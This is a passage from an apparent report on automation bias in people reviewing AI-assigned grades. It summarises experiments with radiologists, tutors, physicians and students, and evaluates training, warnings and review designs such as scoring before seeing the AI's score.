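Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers may be unusually easy to sway because they have no particular expertise or interest in the material. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested specialists in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but the researchers made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

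| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to get the answer right when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. The experienced radiologists seem to have been better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, which is what a reviewer of grades needs to do. If they had only distrusted the AI more, they would also have rejected more of its right suggestions. Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

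The three groups had 27 people in total, an average of nine each. The drop within every group is too large to be due to chance, but the exact differences between the groups are less certain.

The 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists could include help from right suggestions as well as harm from wrong ones. The researchers acknowledged, according to the news site Diagnostic Imaging, that they had not compared these readings with readings made without AI. If inexperienced radiologists would have classified 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, for example, then right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. The harm would be smaller still if the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were also harder than the rest.

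Sánchez adds that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the readings. In clinical practice, radiologists might take more care with real patients, but they might also be less alert because wrong suggestions would be rarer.

A smaller mammography study that Sánchez describes did include unaided readings. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. In grading, the equivalent would be a reviewer who overlooks a lost minus sign because the program didn't flag it. The study had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may be larger or smaller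 elsewhere.

### Tutors compared with crowdworkers

In *AI Knows Best?*, the closest of these experiments to grading, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 crowdworkers to judge whether a tutor's message was good praise, meaning that it was specific and credited effort instead of talent. Two experienced tutors and a learning scientist had decided the correct answers. All participants took a short lesson on effective praise, then judged 20 messages without AI and 20 with each of several ways of displaying GPT-4's verdict. The researchers chose the messages so that GPT-4 was right on 80% of them.

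Because each person also worked without AI, we can see how many errors they would have made anyway. The table gives the share of messages people misjudged, first without AI and then with GPT-4's bare verdict.

| | GPT-4 wrong: without AI | GPT-4 wrong: verdict shown | GPT-4 right: without AI | GPT-4 right: verdict shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | 51.6% | 66.0% | 25.1% | 20.6% |
| Crowdworkers | 53.6% | 75.5% | 22.3% | 13.4% |

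When GPT-4 misjudged a message, tutors who saw its verdict were wrong 66% of the time. Tutors without any AI were wrong on 52% of such messages, so seeing the verdict added only about 14 points to the error rate. For crowdworkers it added 22 points. These messages were also hard for people. Without an unaided group, researchers would have attributed all of these errors to the AI, and this may have happened to some extent with the mammograms.

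Unlike the very experienced radiologists, the tutors resisted GPT-4's right verdicts as well as its wrong ones. Their accuracy rose less than the crowdworkers' when GPT-4 was right and fell less when it was wrong. Seeing the verdict barely changed the tutors' overall accuracy, from 69.6% to 70.3%, while the crowdworkers' rose from 71.4% to 74.2%. Both groups would have reached 80% by accepting every verdict.

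This doesn't make crowdworkers better reviewers in general. If both groups kept the error rates in the table, the tutors would make fewer errors overall once GPT-4 was wrong on more than about 43% of messages. People would probably change their behaviour if the AI were that bad, so 43% is only a rough guide. An organisation also needs people who can notice when an AI grader has become unreliable, and someone who nearly always agrees with it is unlikely to notice.

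The experiment also does not show that expertise is useless. The tutors, who were 22 years old on average, had relevant training and jobs, but without AI they were no more accurate than the crowdworkers at this task. A school should therefore test whether a reviewer can score the work well alone before relying on that person to overrule an AI grader.

In some rounds, Chen and colleagues also showed participants GPT-4's written reasons for its verdicts. The reasons made people more likely to accept the verdicts, whether right or wrong, so overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. Tutors also took longer, spending about 10 seconds on a message with written reasons and about 6 on one with only the verdict. An AI grader's rationale may likewise persuade reviewers without helping them tell good scores from bad ones.

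Doctors may also fail to benefit from an AI that outperforms them. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little. They may have dismissed good advice or asked the wrong questions. With 50 physicians and six cases, the trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit.

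### Evidence that the pull is sometimes weak

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, tried to explain why some experiments find automation bias and others don't. They counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. The participants in those four were all experts doing tasks from their own field. Most of the other nine used either crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, or experts on tasks unlike their usual work. When experts did show automation bias on realistic tasks from their own field, the evidence for it was much weaker.

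Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants had no reason to check carefully. A crowdworker earns more by finishing quickly, while a teacher may have to defend a grade to the student. This is plausible, but they counted studies without weighing them by size or quality, and their breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten. Small studies can also miss a real bias. The mammography experiment is a partial counterexample, because the radiologists were doing the kind of task they do at work and still performed badly. But they had no patients to answer to, which fits the explanation about motivation.

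Among experts, the kind of case probably matters too. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people often ignore the AI on clear-cut cases and rely on it more when the evidence is mixed. In grading, a reviewer would probably reject an absurd score for an excellent essay but accept a questionable 62 for an uneven one. Scores for uneven essays are also the hardest to check.

A small check in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict Schroeder and colleagues. Two annotators reviewed an LLM's labels for 40 Polish texts. For each text, they decided which of 24 labels applied, covering the emotions it would evoke, such as anger, and its tone. They agreed with each other and with the model 70–80% of the time. When the researchers then hid the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50% longer, so they went back to showing the labels.

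This is weak evidence for showing labels in general. With two annotators, one unusually independent person could have produced the result, and the researchers gave no figure for the "slight" fall. They also didn't say whether the blind round used new texts. If it reused the same texts, the annotators may have remembered the model's labels.

The two results may also be compatible. A suggestion can change someone's answer only if they would otherwise have answered differently. Langner's annotators agreed with their model most of the time even when they worked blind, so its suggestions could change few answers. In New York, the control group chose only 40% of GPT-4's labels. An organisation can check which case applies to it by having people score a sample blind. If their scores nearly always match the AI grader's, showing the score can't do much harm on most of the work. The few differences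 still matter, because they include the errors that the reviewer is there to catch.

### Biases that need no AI score

Hiding the AI's score does not remove a reviewer's other biases. These biases affect both the reviewer's corrections and the blind scores that an organisation uses to judge an AI grader.

#### Expectations

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's reputation changes how people rate it. Each of 162 crowdworkers used one of six LLMs to create an image, write a message and invent funny acronyms. Beforehand, each person saw a page that described the model accurately or presented it as a better or worse one. For example, someone might have used GPT-3.5 while believing it was GPT-5.

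Before using the model, people who had read the inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the deflated one. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but did not close. The quality of what people made with the model depended on its real capability, and the description had no significant effect on it. People's opinions of the model changed mainly with whether it had met their expectations and how capable they felt using it. The quality of their results did not predict the change.

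That last finding is weaker than it looks. GPT-5 scored the results, and its scores correlated only weakly (0.30) with those of human raters. The human raters agreed with each other no better. Such a noisy measure of quality makes a real relationship hard to detect. The scores still showed differences between strong and weak models, so they weren't meaningless.

The participants rated a tool they had used rather than scoring a piece of work against a rubric. A rubric should leave less room for reputation, but a reviewer who knows that an answer came from a leading model, or that an essay came from the top student in the class, may still read a vague sentence generously. Knowing the source can also lower a score. Morabito and colleagues cite research in which people rated content lower when it carried an AI label, regardless of its quality. The simplest precaution is to record who or what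 wrote each piece, for later analysis, but hide that information from the reviewer.

Reviewers can also have expectations about the AI grader. Someone who has heard that it is 95% accurate will probably check less carefully than someone who has heard that it failed half a class last year. Morabito and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's trust in a model was affected by its stated accuracy as well as the accuracy they observed. Managers who promote an AI grader when they introduce it may therefore weaken the review they are relying on.

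#### Length and confident tone

In the study by Corsi and colleagues, people gave higher marks to longer assignments, which may reflect either a bias or better work. To test its reviewers for this bias, an organisation could take 20 short answers and write a padded version of each that adds no content. Some reviewers would score the short versions and others the padded ones, without seeing any AI score. If the padded versions averaged 3.6 points and the short ones 3.2, the reviewers would be giving 0.4 points for padding.

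A similar test would work for tone, with one version that hedges and another that states the same claims flatly. Direct evidence on tone is limited. Morabito and colleagues cite studies in which evaluators relied on misleading features of language and misjudged confidence, but didn't examine either problem themselves. Sánchez considers it plausible that an LLM's fluent, assured language makes people more likely to accept its errors, but notes that none of the studies in the review tested this directly. A reviewer of grades may encounter such language twice, in the student's answer and in the AI grader's rationale.

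#### Halo

Sunkavalli's comparison showed that human graders are also prone to the halo effect, so their blind sub-scores are an imperfect standard for judging an AI grader's. If a reviewer gives higher marks for referencing when the argument is better, an AI grader that counts the references correctly will appear to be wrong.

One way to limit this is to have different people score different criteria, so that nobody's opinion of the argument can affect the mark for referencing. This costs more because several people must read each essay, so it may only be practical for the sample that an organisation uses to measure its AI grader.

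#### Drift over a long session

A reviewer may become harsher, more lenient or less attentive after hours of work. Sánchez cites evidence that clinicians' vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people who search through text or images can tire and start looking only at what the AI has highlighted. Neither finding comes from grading, so it is uncertain how much fatigue affects people who review grades.

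An organisation can measure drift if reviewers receive the work in random order. Suppose that a reviewer scores 200 essays blind, and that the marks typically vary by about 10 points around their average. The first 50 and the last 50 should then have similar averages. A difference of 2 points could easily be chance, since the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{10^2}{50}+\frac{10^2}{50}} = 2.$$

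A difference of 6 points would be three standard errors, which would be good evidence that the reviewer's standard has shifted. If the order isn't random, for example because strong classes come first, the comparison is useless.

When reviewers can see the AI's scores, an organisation can also compare the share that each reviewer keeps early and late in the session. If a reviewer keeps 80% of the first 50 scores and 95% of the last 50, the rise is larger than chance alone usually produces. The reviewer may have become tired, or may have learned that the AI grader deserves more trust. The organisation can distinguish between these by planting wrong scores at both ends of the session, because a tired reviewer will miss more of the late ones.

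## Trials of training and warnings for reviewers

If reviewers accept wrong verdicts because they trust the AI too much, an obvious remedy is to teach them about the danger with a course or a warning before they start. This costs far less than having people score everything blind. Researchers have tested several kinds of instruction, mostly on people diagnosing diseases, solving puzzles or sorting images. Short texts and warnings have had mixed results, and the clearest gains came from practice with immediate feedback.

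Whether training works depends on its effect on both undercorrection and overcorrection. A trial that measures only how people handle wrong advice can't show whether they became more discerning or just more suspicious.

### General AI literacy

Twenty hours of training did not protect a group of physicians in Pakistan from bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians who had completed the 20-hour course, which covered what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. A randomly chosen half received the recommendations unmodified. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six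 cases.

Physicians given unmodified advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval, 8 to 20). The physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unmodified advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

The flawed recommendations probably did more harm per case than these averages suggest. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the entire raw difference of 11.6 points came from the other half of the cases, which works out to about 23 points per flawed case. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians never saw the bad advice.

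The trial shows that trained physicians are still vulnerable to flawed advice, but it couldn't measure the effect of the course, because everyone had taken it. That would have required two more groups of untrained physicians, one given the same sound recommendations and the other the same flawed ones. If flawed advice had lowered the untrained physicians' scores by 28 points, the course would have halved the harm; if by 14, it would have made no difference. A later trial of nudges during the work, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also recruited only physicians trained in AI.

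The West Point cadets, who followed wrong advice less often than the public, had received training in both AI and military decision-making. But they also expect to use such systems in combat, which may make them more careful. Only 236 of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey. The researchers acknowledge in *What is Human in Judgment?* that they can't prove the training made the difference.

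#### Two school studies with different results

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, did include an untrained group. They randomly assigned Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The longer text included screenshots of real errors and took pupils about four minutes. All the pupils then solved eight maths puzzles. For each one, they saw ChatGPT's solution and either accepted it or chose another answer. Four of the solutions were wrong.

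| | Short introduction (17 pupils) | Longer text (19 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right solutions rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The difference in accepting wrong solutions could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the averages and spreads that Puppart and Aru report, runs from a 27-point reduction to a 13-point increase, so the trial was too small to show that such a text has no effect. The increase in rejecting right solutions was statistically significant.

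If both differences are real, the longer text would prevent about 4 wrong acceptances and cause about 9 wrong rejections in 100 puzzles with 50 wrong solutions. With only 10 wrong solutions, which is closer to the error rate of a usable AI grader, it would prevent about 1 wrong acceptance and cause about 16 wrong rejections.

Even when pupils rejected a wrong solution, they usually failed to find the right answer, succeeding only 22 times out of 69 across the two groups. A lesson on how ChatGPT works is unlikely to fix this, because people also need to know how to solve the problem or, in a reviewer's case, how to score the answer.

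Puppart and Aru excluded five pupils who read the text in under 30 seconds. Busy reviewers will skim too, so a compulsory text may have even less effect at work. But the researchers cite two earlier experiments in which a short text reduced over-reliance, in one case after only five minutes of reading. They suggest that people may trust a real chatbot differently from the simulated AI systems in earlier experiments.

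A French study had more encouraging results with a longer and more practical lesson. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, taught a two-hour workshop to pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils discussed common problems in chatbot answers. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, evaluated the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, these pupils and others who had not attended the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot's help.

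The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half of these prompts left out important information. Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the control group. They still accepted most of the good prompts (74.4%, against 79.2% in the control group), so there was little sign that they distrusted every prompt. Their final answers averaged 11.4 points out of 20, about one point more than the control group's.

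The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Clerc and colleagues gave French pupils two hours of instruction, compared with four minutes in Puppart and Aru's study, and had them practise evaluating answers instead of only reading about errors. Clerc and colleagues mainly measured how pupils handled prompts, whereas Puppart and Aru measured whether pupils accepted a wrong solution, which is closer to what a reviewer does. Clerc and colleagues also asked pupils whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and the workshop group's judgments depended more on the quality of the prompt. This suggests better judgment, although it is a less direct test than counting the wrong answers each group accepted.

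The French study is also weaker evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. The workshop classes may have been better at science, which could account for a one-point difference. The result also depends on GPT-4o, which scored the final answers, although the researchers first compared its scores with those of human raters on about a tenth of the answers.

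Neither study supports judging a course by what trainees say about it. The Estonian pupils who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they weren't clearly better at resisting its errors. In France, pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI had practically no correlation (0.01) with their scores on the science problems.

Medical students may not notice when an AI has misled them, even after a lesson on its limitations. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They had noticed its influence but apparently couldn't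 tell whether it had helped. All the students attended the lecture before ranking any diagnoses, so the study can't show how much the lecture helped.

### Warnings about AI errors

A warning takes seconds to read and needs no trainer. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments with an invented disease. Participants saw images of tissue with dark and light cells and used the more common colour to decide whether a patient was ill. They classified 60 samples with an AI's advice and then another 25 without it. The AI gave wrong advice on 10 of the 60, all of them samples in which one particular colour had a narrow majority of 60% to 40%.

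In the first experiment, 175 students were told either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the second, 198 people were told that AI can reduce human error, and about half of them also read that it can make biased or wrong recommendations. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Information about the AI | With the AI's wrong advice | Later, without the AI |
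|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: none | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | about 17% | about 14% |

The general warning roughly halved the errors, and the overall difference between the two groups in that experiment was statistically significant. The evidence about wording is weaker. In their abstract, Vicente and Matute favour stating the error rate over stating the accuracy. The group told the error rate did better on average than the group told the accuracy, but the difference was not significant. Only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group with no information, and only in the second half of the trials with AI advice. An organisation has some reason to tell reviewers that its AI grader makes mistakes, but little reason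 to worry about whether it quotes the error rate or the accuracy.

Estimating the AI's error rate more accurately did not stop students from accepting its wrong advice. The actual rate was 17%. Students who had received no information about it guessed 22% on average, closer than either informed group, yet they accepted the most wrong advice. A reviewer may likewise know that an AI grader gets one score in six wrong and still fail to recognise the wrong ones.

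The warnings caused no noticeable increase in errors when the AI was right, which is encouraging, but the task was easy. Participants had to pass a practice test first, and anyone who looked carefully could usually see which colour was more common, so a warned participant only needed to look again. The Estonian pupils faced harder puzzles, and their doubts led them to reject correct solutions. This difference in difficulty may be why the results differ. If so, a warning should help reviewers more with catching a missing unit than with judging a doubtful mark for the quality of an argument.

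Warnings also did not prevent all of the harm. In the third experiment, people who had read the warning and received the AI's advice still made more errors than people who worked without advice. If the advice is wrong often enough on a task that people can do well alone, removing it may work better than warning about it.

The right-hand column of the table shows that people went on repeating the AI's error after it had stopped advising them, especially if they had not read a warning. A reviewer who confirms an AI grader's scores in the morning may therefore repeat its errors when scoring blind in the afternoon. These experiments did not test this with grades, but using different people for the two jobs would avoid the risk.

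Stronger warnings are not necessarily better. Peters and Scharlau had people classify images with help from an AI whose advice they gradually made worse. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it, according to TRR 318's *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, an announcement from the researchers' own project in Paderborn. A warning that specifies what to check seems safer than one that urges general distrust, though these experiments did not compare the two.

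### Practice on known AI errors

Trainees can also learn about an AI's errors by encountering some before the real work begins. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated process-control system with the help of an automated fault-finder. Some experienced its failures during training, while others only heard that it could fail. Those who had experienced the failures later checked more of the information needed to verify its diagnoses. With so few participants, the experiment provides little evidence of how many wrong diagnoses such training would prevent.

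A larger study, *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), found that practice can make people too suspicious. It asked 234 people to decide whether hotel reviews came from real guests or from people who had never stayed there. An AI classified each review and highlighted ten words that had influenced its answer. Three of the four groups first practised on eight reviews. They corrected the highlights, said whether the AI's answer was right, and got feedback after each review.

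Participants relied on the AI less but didn't get better at telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones, although the researchers had hoped they would learn when to trust it. They also didn't estimate its accuracy any better, and those who saw its weaknesses early in the practice tended to underestimate it.

One likely reason is that the AI was right on only four of the eight practice reviews, but on 80% of the reviews in the real task. The researchers chose the lower rate to encourage critical thinking without revealing how accurate the AI was. A participant who judged the AI by the practice reviews would have concluded that it was no better than chance. First impressions probably mattered too. Vicente and Matute were concerned enough about them to keep the AI's errors out of the first ten samples in their experiments.

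Practice seems to work better when people get enough feedback to learn a pattern. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots for one second, then showed them which colour an AI thought had more dots and how confident it was. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether they were correct. The AI was right half the time. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so people could do well only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

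In one group, the AI was overconfident. Participants accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first 10 of 50 trials but only 19% in the last 10, when they also accepted 92% of its right answers. They had become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, not just more suspicious. The experiment typically took about nine minutes.

Some patterns were harder to learn. In another group, the AI was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident. That group's accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of its members were still at 60% or less over the last 20 trials. In each of the other groups, fewer than 15% scored that low.

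Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple model. If the AI reports confidence $c$, the person believes that it is right with probability $v$, where

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

Here $b$ is the person's general trust in the AI, and $w$ is how much weight the person gives to its confidence. After the feedback, let $g$ be 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The person then adjusts both values in proportion to the surprise, $g - v$:

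$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,(g-v), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,(g-v)\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ set the size of the adjustment. For example, a person with the average starting values in the experiment, $b = 0.60$ and $w = 0.69$, thinks the AI has an 89% chance of being right when it reports 90% confidence. If the AI turns out to be wrong and both learning rates are 0.18 (a value chosen for illustration), $b$ falls to 0.44 and $w$ to 0.34. The next time the AI reports 90%, the person will think the chance is only about 76%.

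In this model, people learn only when they find out whether the AI was right, and reviewers rarely find out. If a reviewer approves an incorrect score of 4, they won't hear about the mistake unless the student appeals, and a student who got too many points has no reason to. Months of ordinary reviewing may therefore teach less than an hour of practice on answers whose correct scores are known.

The dot task made learning unusually easy, though. The AI's confidence separated its right and wrong answers so well that a perfect learner could have judged 97% of them correctly. Real AI graders may give no such signal, and Corsi and colleagues found the confidence of the models they tested uninformative. Participants also had no student work to read, so the experiment shows that people can learn to interpret a confidence score, but not that they can learn to spot a badly graded essay.

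### Training people to score

Practising on AI errors is of limited use to a reviewer who can't tell a right score from a wrong one. The Estonian pupils often failed to find the right answer themselves, and Chen and colleagues' tutors misjudged about 30% of messages even when working without AI. Psychologists who study job performance ratings have worked on this problem for decades and developed a method called frame-of-reference training.

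The training aims to get every rater to apply the same standard. The trainer explains each criterion and shows examples of weak, average and strong work. Trainees then score practice cases, compare their scores with experts' scores and discuss the differences. In the earlier physics question, a trainee might give two points for working that contains two sign errors, because the final value is right. The expert would give no points for the working and explain that the errors happened to cancel out.

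Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many trials, support this method. *Rater Training for Performance Appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) found that it improved the accuracy of ratings by about 0.8 standard deviations. *Rater Training Revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included more than four times as many studies and put the improvement at about 0.5 standard deviations, with larger gains on some measures of accuracy than on others. If accuracy follows a bell curve, an improvement of 0.5 standard deviations means the average trained rater is more accurate than about 69% of untrained ones.

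Frame-of-reference training addresses the reviewer's ability to score, which the AI literacy courses and warnings left out. It should make blind scores better and corrections more accurate. But in the trials, people rated other people's performance without seeing an AI's score, so the results don't show whether the training helps a reviewer resist a visible score. The training also makes raters agree with the chosen experts, so if those experts are too harsh, the trainees will learn to be too harsh as well.

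People can also train to resist anchoring itself. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) ran two experiments in which people either watched a video about several biases or played a computer game that gave them practice and personal feedback. One experiment covered anchoring and two other biases. Across both experiments, the games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced it by at least 19% both times. These figures combine several biases and come from test questions rather than real work. Still, as in the school studies, practice with feedback seems to work better than explanation alone.

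### A training session for reviewers of AI grades

None of these trials tested people who review AI grades. Chen and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but all its participants took the same short lesson beforehand, so it had no untrained group to compare them with.

Most of the trials also measured the effect of training within the same session. Clerc and colleagues waited two days, and Morewedge and colleagues waited two months or more, but their training had nothing to do with AI. An organisation therefore can't assume that training will still help reviewers months later.

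The following session combines the most promising parts. It would take just under three hours for short answers, and longer for essays.

| Step | What the reviewer does | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone (40 minutes) | Scores 10 answers without AI, then compares each score with an expert's and discusses the differences | Well tested on job performance ratings, as frame-of-reference training |
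| Study the AI grader (15 minutes) | Looks at real examples of its errors, and of work that it scores well | Teaching about errors has had mixed results. Puppart and Aru recommend including strengths, but did not test this |
| Review with feedback (45 minutes) | Keeps or changes the AI's score on 30 answers, names the rubric line behind each change, and sees the correct score after each decision | Feedback worked in Li and Steyvers' dot task. Naming the rubric line is untested |
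| Practise at a realistic error rate (30 minutes) | Reviews 40 answers with about as many errors as in real work | Untested, but meant to prevent the excessive distrust that He and colleagues found |
| Read a warning (1 minute) | Reads that the AI grader makes mistakes, and which kinds to look for | General warnings reduced errors in Vicente and Matute's easy task. Adding the kinds of error is untested |
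| Take a test (40 minutes) | Reviews 60 new answers without feedback, while the trainer counts both kinds of error | Common as a way to measure reliance, but not tested as part of training |

The session needs two rounds of practice because reviewers would see too few errors to learn from at a realistic error rate. If an AI grader is wrong once in 20 answers, a set of 30 will contain only one or two errors. The trainer could instead make 10 of the 30 scores wrong and tell the reviewers that this is far more than they will see at work. The second round of 40 answers, with about two errors, would then let them get used to the real rate.

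Reviewers should practise on scores from the organisation's own AI grader, including the kinds of errors that local checks have found. If the grader mainly marks weak essays too generously, practising on essays that it marks too harshly would teach reviewers to change scores in the wrong direction. After a model update, the trainer should replace any examples that no longer match the grader's behaviour.

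The test needs a large share of wrong scores too, perhaps 20 out of 60. Even then, it gives only a rough idea of how good one reviewer is. Someone who misses 6 of the 20 has a measured undercorrection rate of 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 52%. A group's results are more reliable, so the test is better for judging the training than for ranking reviewers.

An organisation with enough reviewers could use the same test to run the missing trial. It would train a randomly chosen half of them, test everyone, and then train the rest. Suppose untrained reviewers miss 50% of wrong scores and the training should reduce this to 35%. For an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, each half would need to judge about 170 wrong scores, or about 20 for each of nine reviewers. The real number would be higher, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. The organisation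 should also compare how many right scores each half changed. To learn how long the effect lasts, it could delay training the untrained half and test everyone again two months later, or count errors on seeded cases in the live work.

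## Experiments on how the review is organised

Besides training reviewers beforehand, an organisation can change the review itself, for example when the AI's score appears, how much work it takes to reject that score, and what else the reviewer sees. Researchers have mostly tested such changes on other tasks, from judging defendants to pricing used cars, so the effects may differ in size for grades.

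### Scoring before seeing the AI's score

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people to read witness testimonies about three fictional defendants and rate each one's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system also rated each defendant. One group saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group gave their own judgment first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it. For the last defendant, the AI's rating contradicted the testimonies.

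In that case, 66.2% of the people who judged first gave the answer that the testimonies supported, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the AI's wrong rating. But most of this advantage disappeared when the first group saw the rating too. The table shows what each group did when asked to confirm or change it.

| Response to the AI's wrong rating | Judged first (74 people) | Saw the AI first (76 people) |
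|---|---|---|
| Gave the right answer | 43% | 34% |
| Chose "medium" | 43% | 46% |
| Kept the AI's answer | 14% | 20% |

The 9-point difference in right answers could easily be due to chance. At least 17 of the 49 people who had been right on their own gave up the right answer after seeing the AI's. Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the AI's wrong rating, although *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites this experiment as evidence of blind agreement. A more common mistake was to settle on "medium", as a reviewer who had written down a 2 might compromise on a 3 after seeing the AI's 4.

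A second experiment, with 260 people, nine cases and clearer testimonies, gave similar results. When the testimonies pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who saw the AI's rating before judging put the probability of guilt at 28 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 for people who judged first. Once both groups had seen the AI's ratings, only about 30% of each group were right on all three cases in which the AI was wrong.

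Judging before seeing the AI's score therefore seems to produce a good first judgment, but it doesn't seem to protect the final one from the AI's influence. A reviewer who has to commit to a score must read the work, and the recorded score shows what they thought before the AI could influence them. If the software then lets them overwrite that score, much of the benefit may be lost. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person should decide first, the AI should give a second opinion, and a third party should settle any difference. In grading, the software could lock a reviewer's score of 2 and pass the answer to someone else if the AI grader gave it a 4.

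Judging first can also make people stubborn. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions*, who estimated tumour percentages before seeing the AI's figure, seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their own estimate, whether or not the AI was right. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions helped doctors before they had formed a hypothesis but hardly helped afterwards. In the first experiment with defendants, people who saw the AI's assessment first did better than those who judged first on the two cases where the AI was right (63% got both right, against 35%), but not in the second experiment. However, Agudo and colleagues cite an earlier study of bail decisions in which people were most accurate when they judged both before and after seeing the AI's assessment.

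#### What it costs in time

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk (2026) compared AI that recommends an answer with AI support built around hypotheses. Decisions took an average of 28.9 seconds with recommendations and 48.5 with hypothesis-driven support, and accuracy did not differ significantly. Compared with a control group, recommendations lowered people's decision threshold (how much evidence they wanted before giving a positive answer), while hypothesis-driven support did not significantly change it. The extra 20 seconds may have kept people's thresholds steadier without improving their accuracy.

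When reviewers make their own judgment first, looking at the AI's answer afterwards adds relatively little time if it matches theirs. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made one decision before seeing the AI's suggestion and another after. The second decision took about half as long when the suggestion matched their first decision as when it didn't.

Suppose a reviewer needs 60 seconds to score a short answer before seeing the AI score, then 11 seconds to look at an AI score that matches or 20 seconds to look at one that differs. If 80% of the scores match, each answer takes about 73 seconds, and 200 answers take about 4 hours. If the same reviewer can check an AI score that is visible from the start in 30 seconds, 200 answers take 1 hour 40 minutes. Nearly all the additional time goes into the reviewer's own score. An organisation that can't do this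 for every answer could require it for a random sample and for work close to a pass mark.

### Making it as easy to reject a score as to accept it

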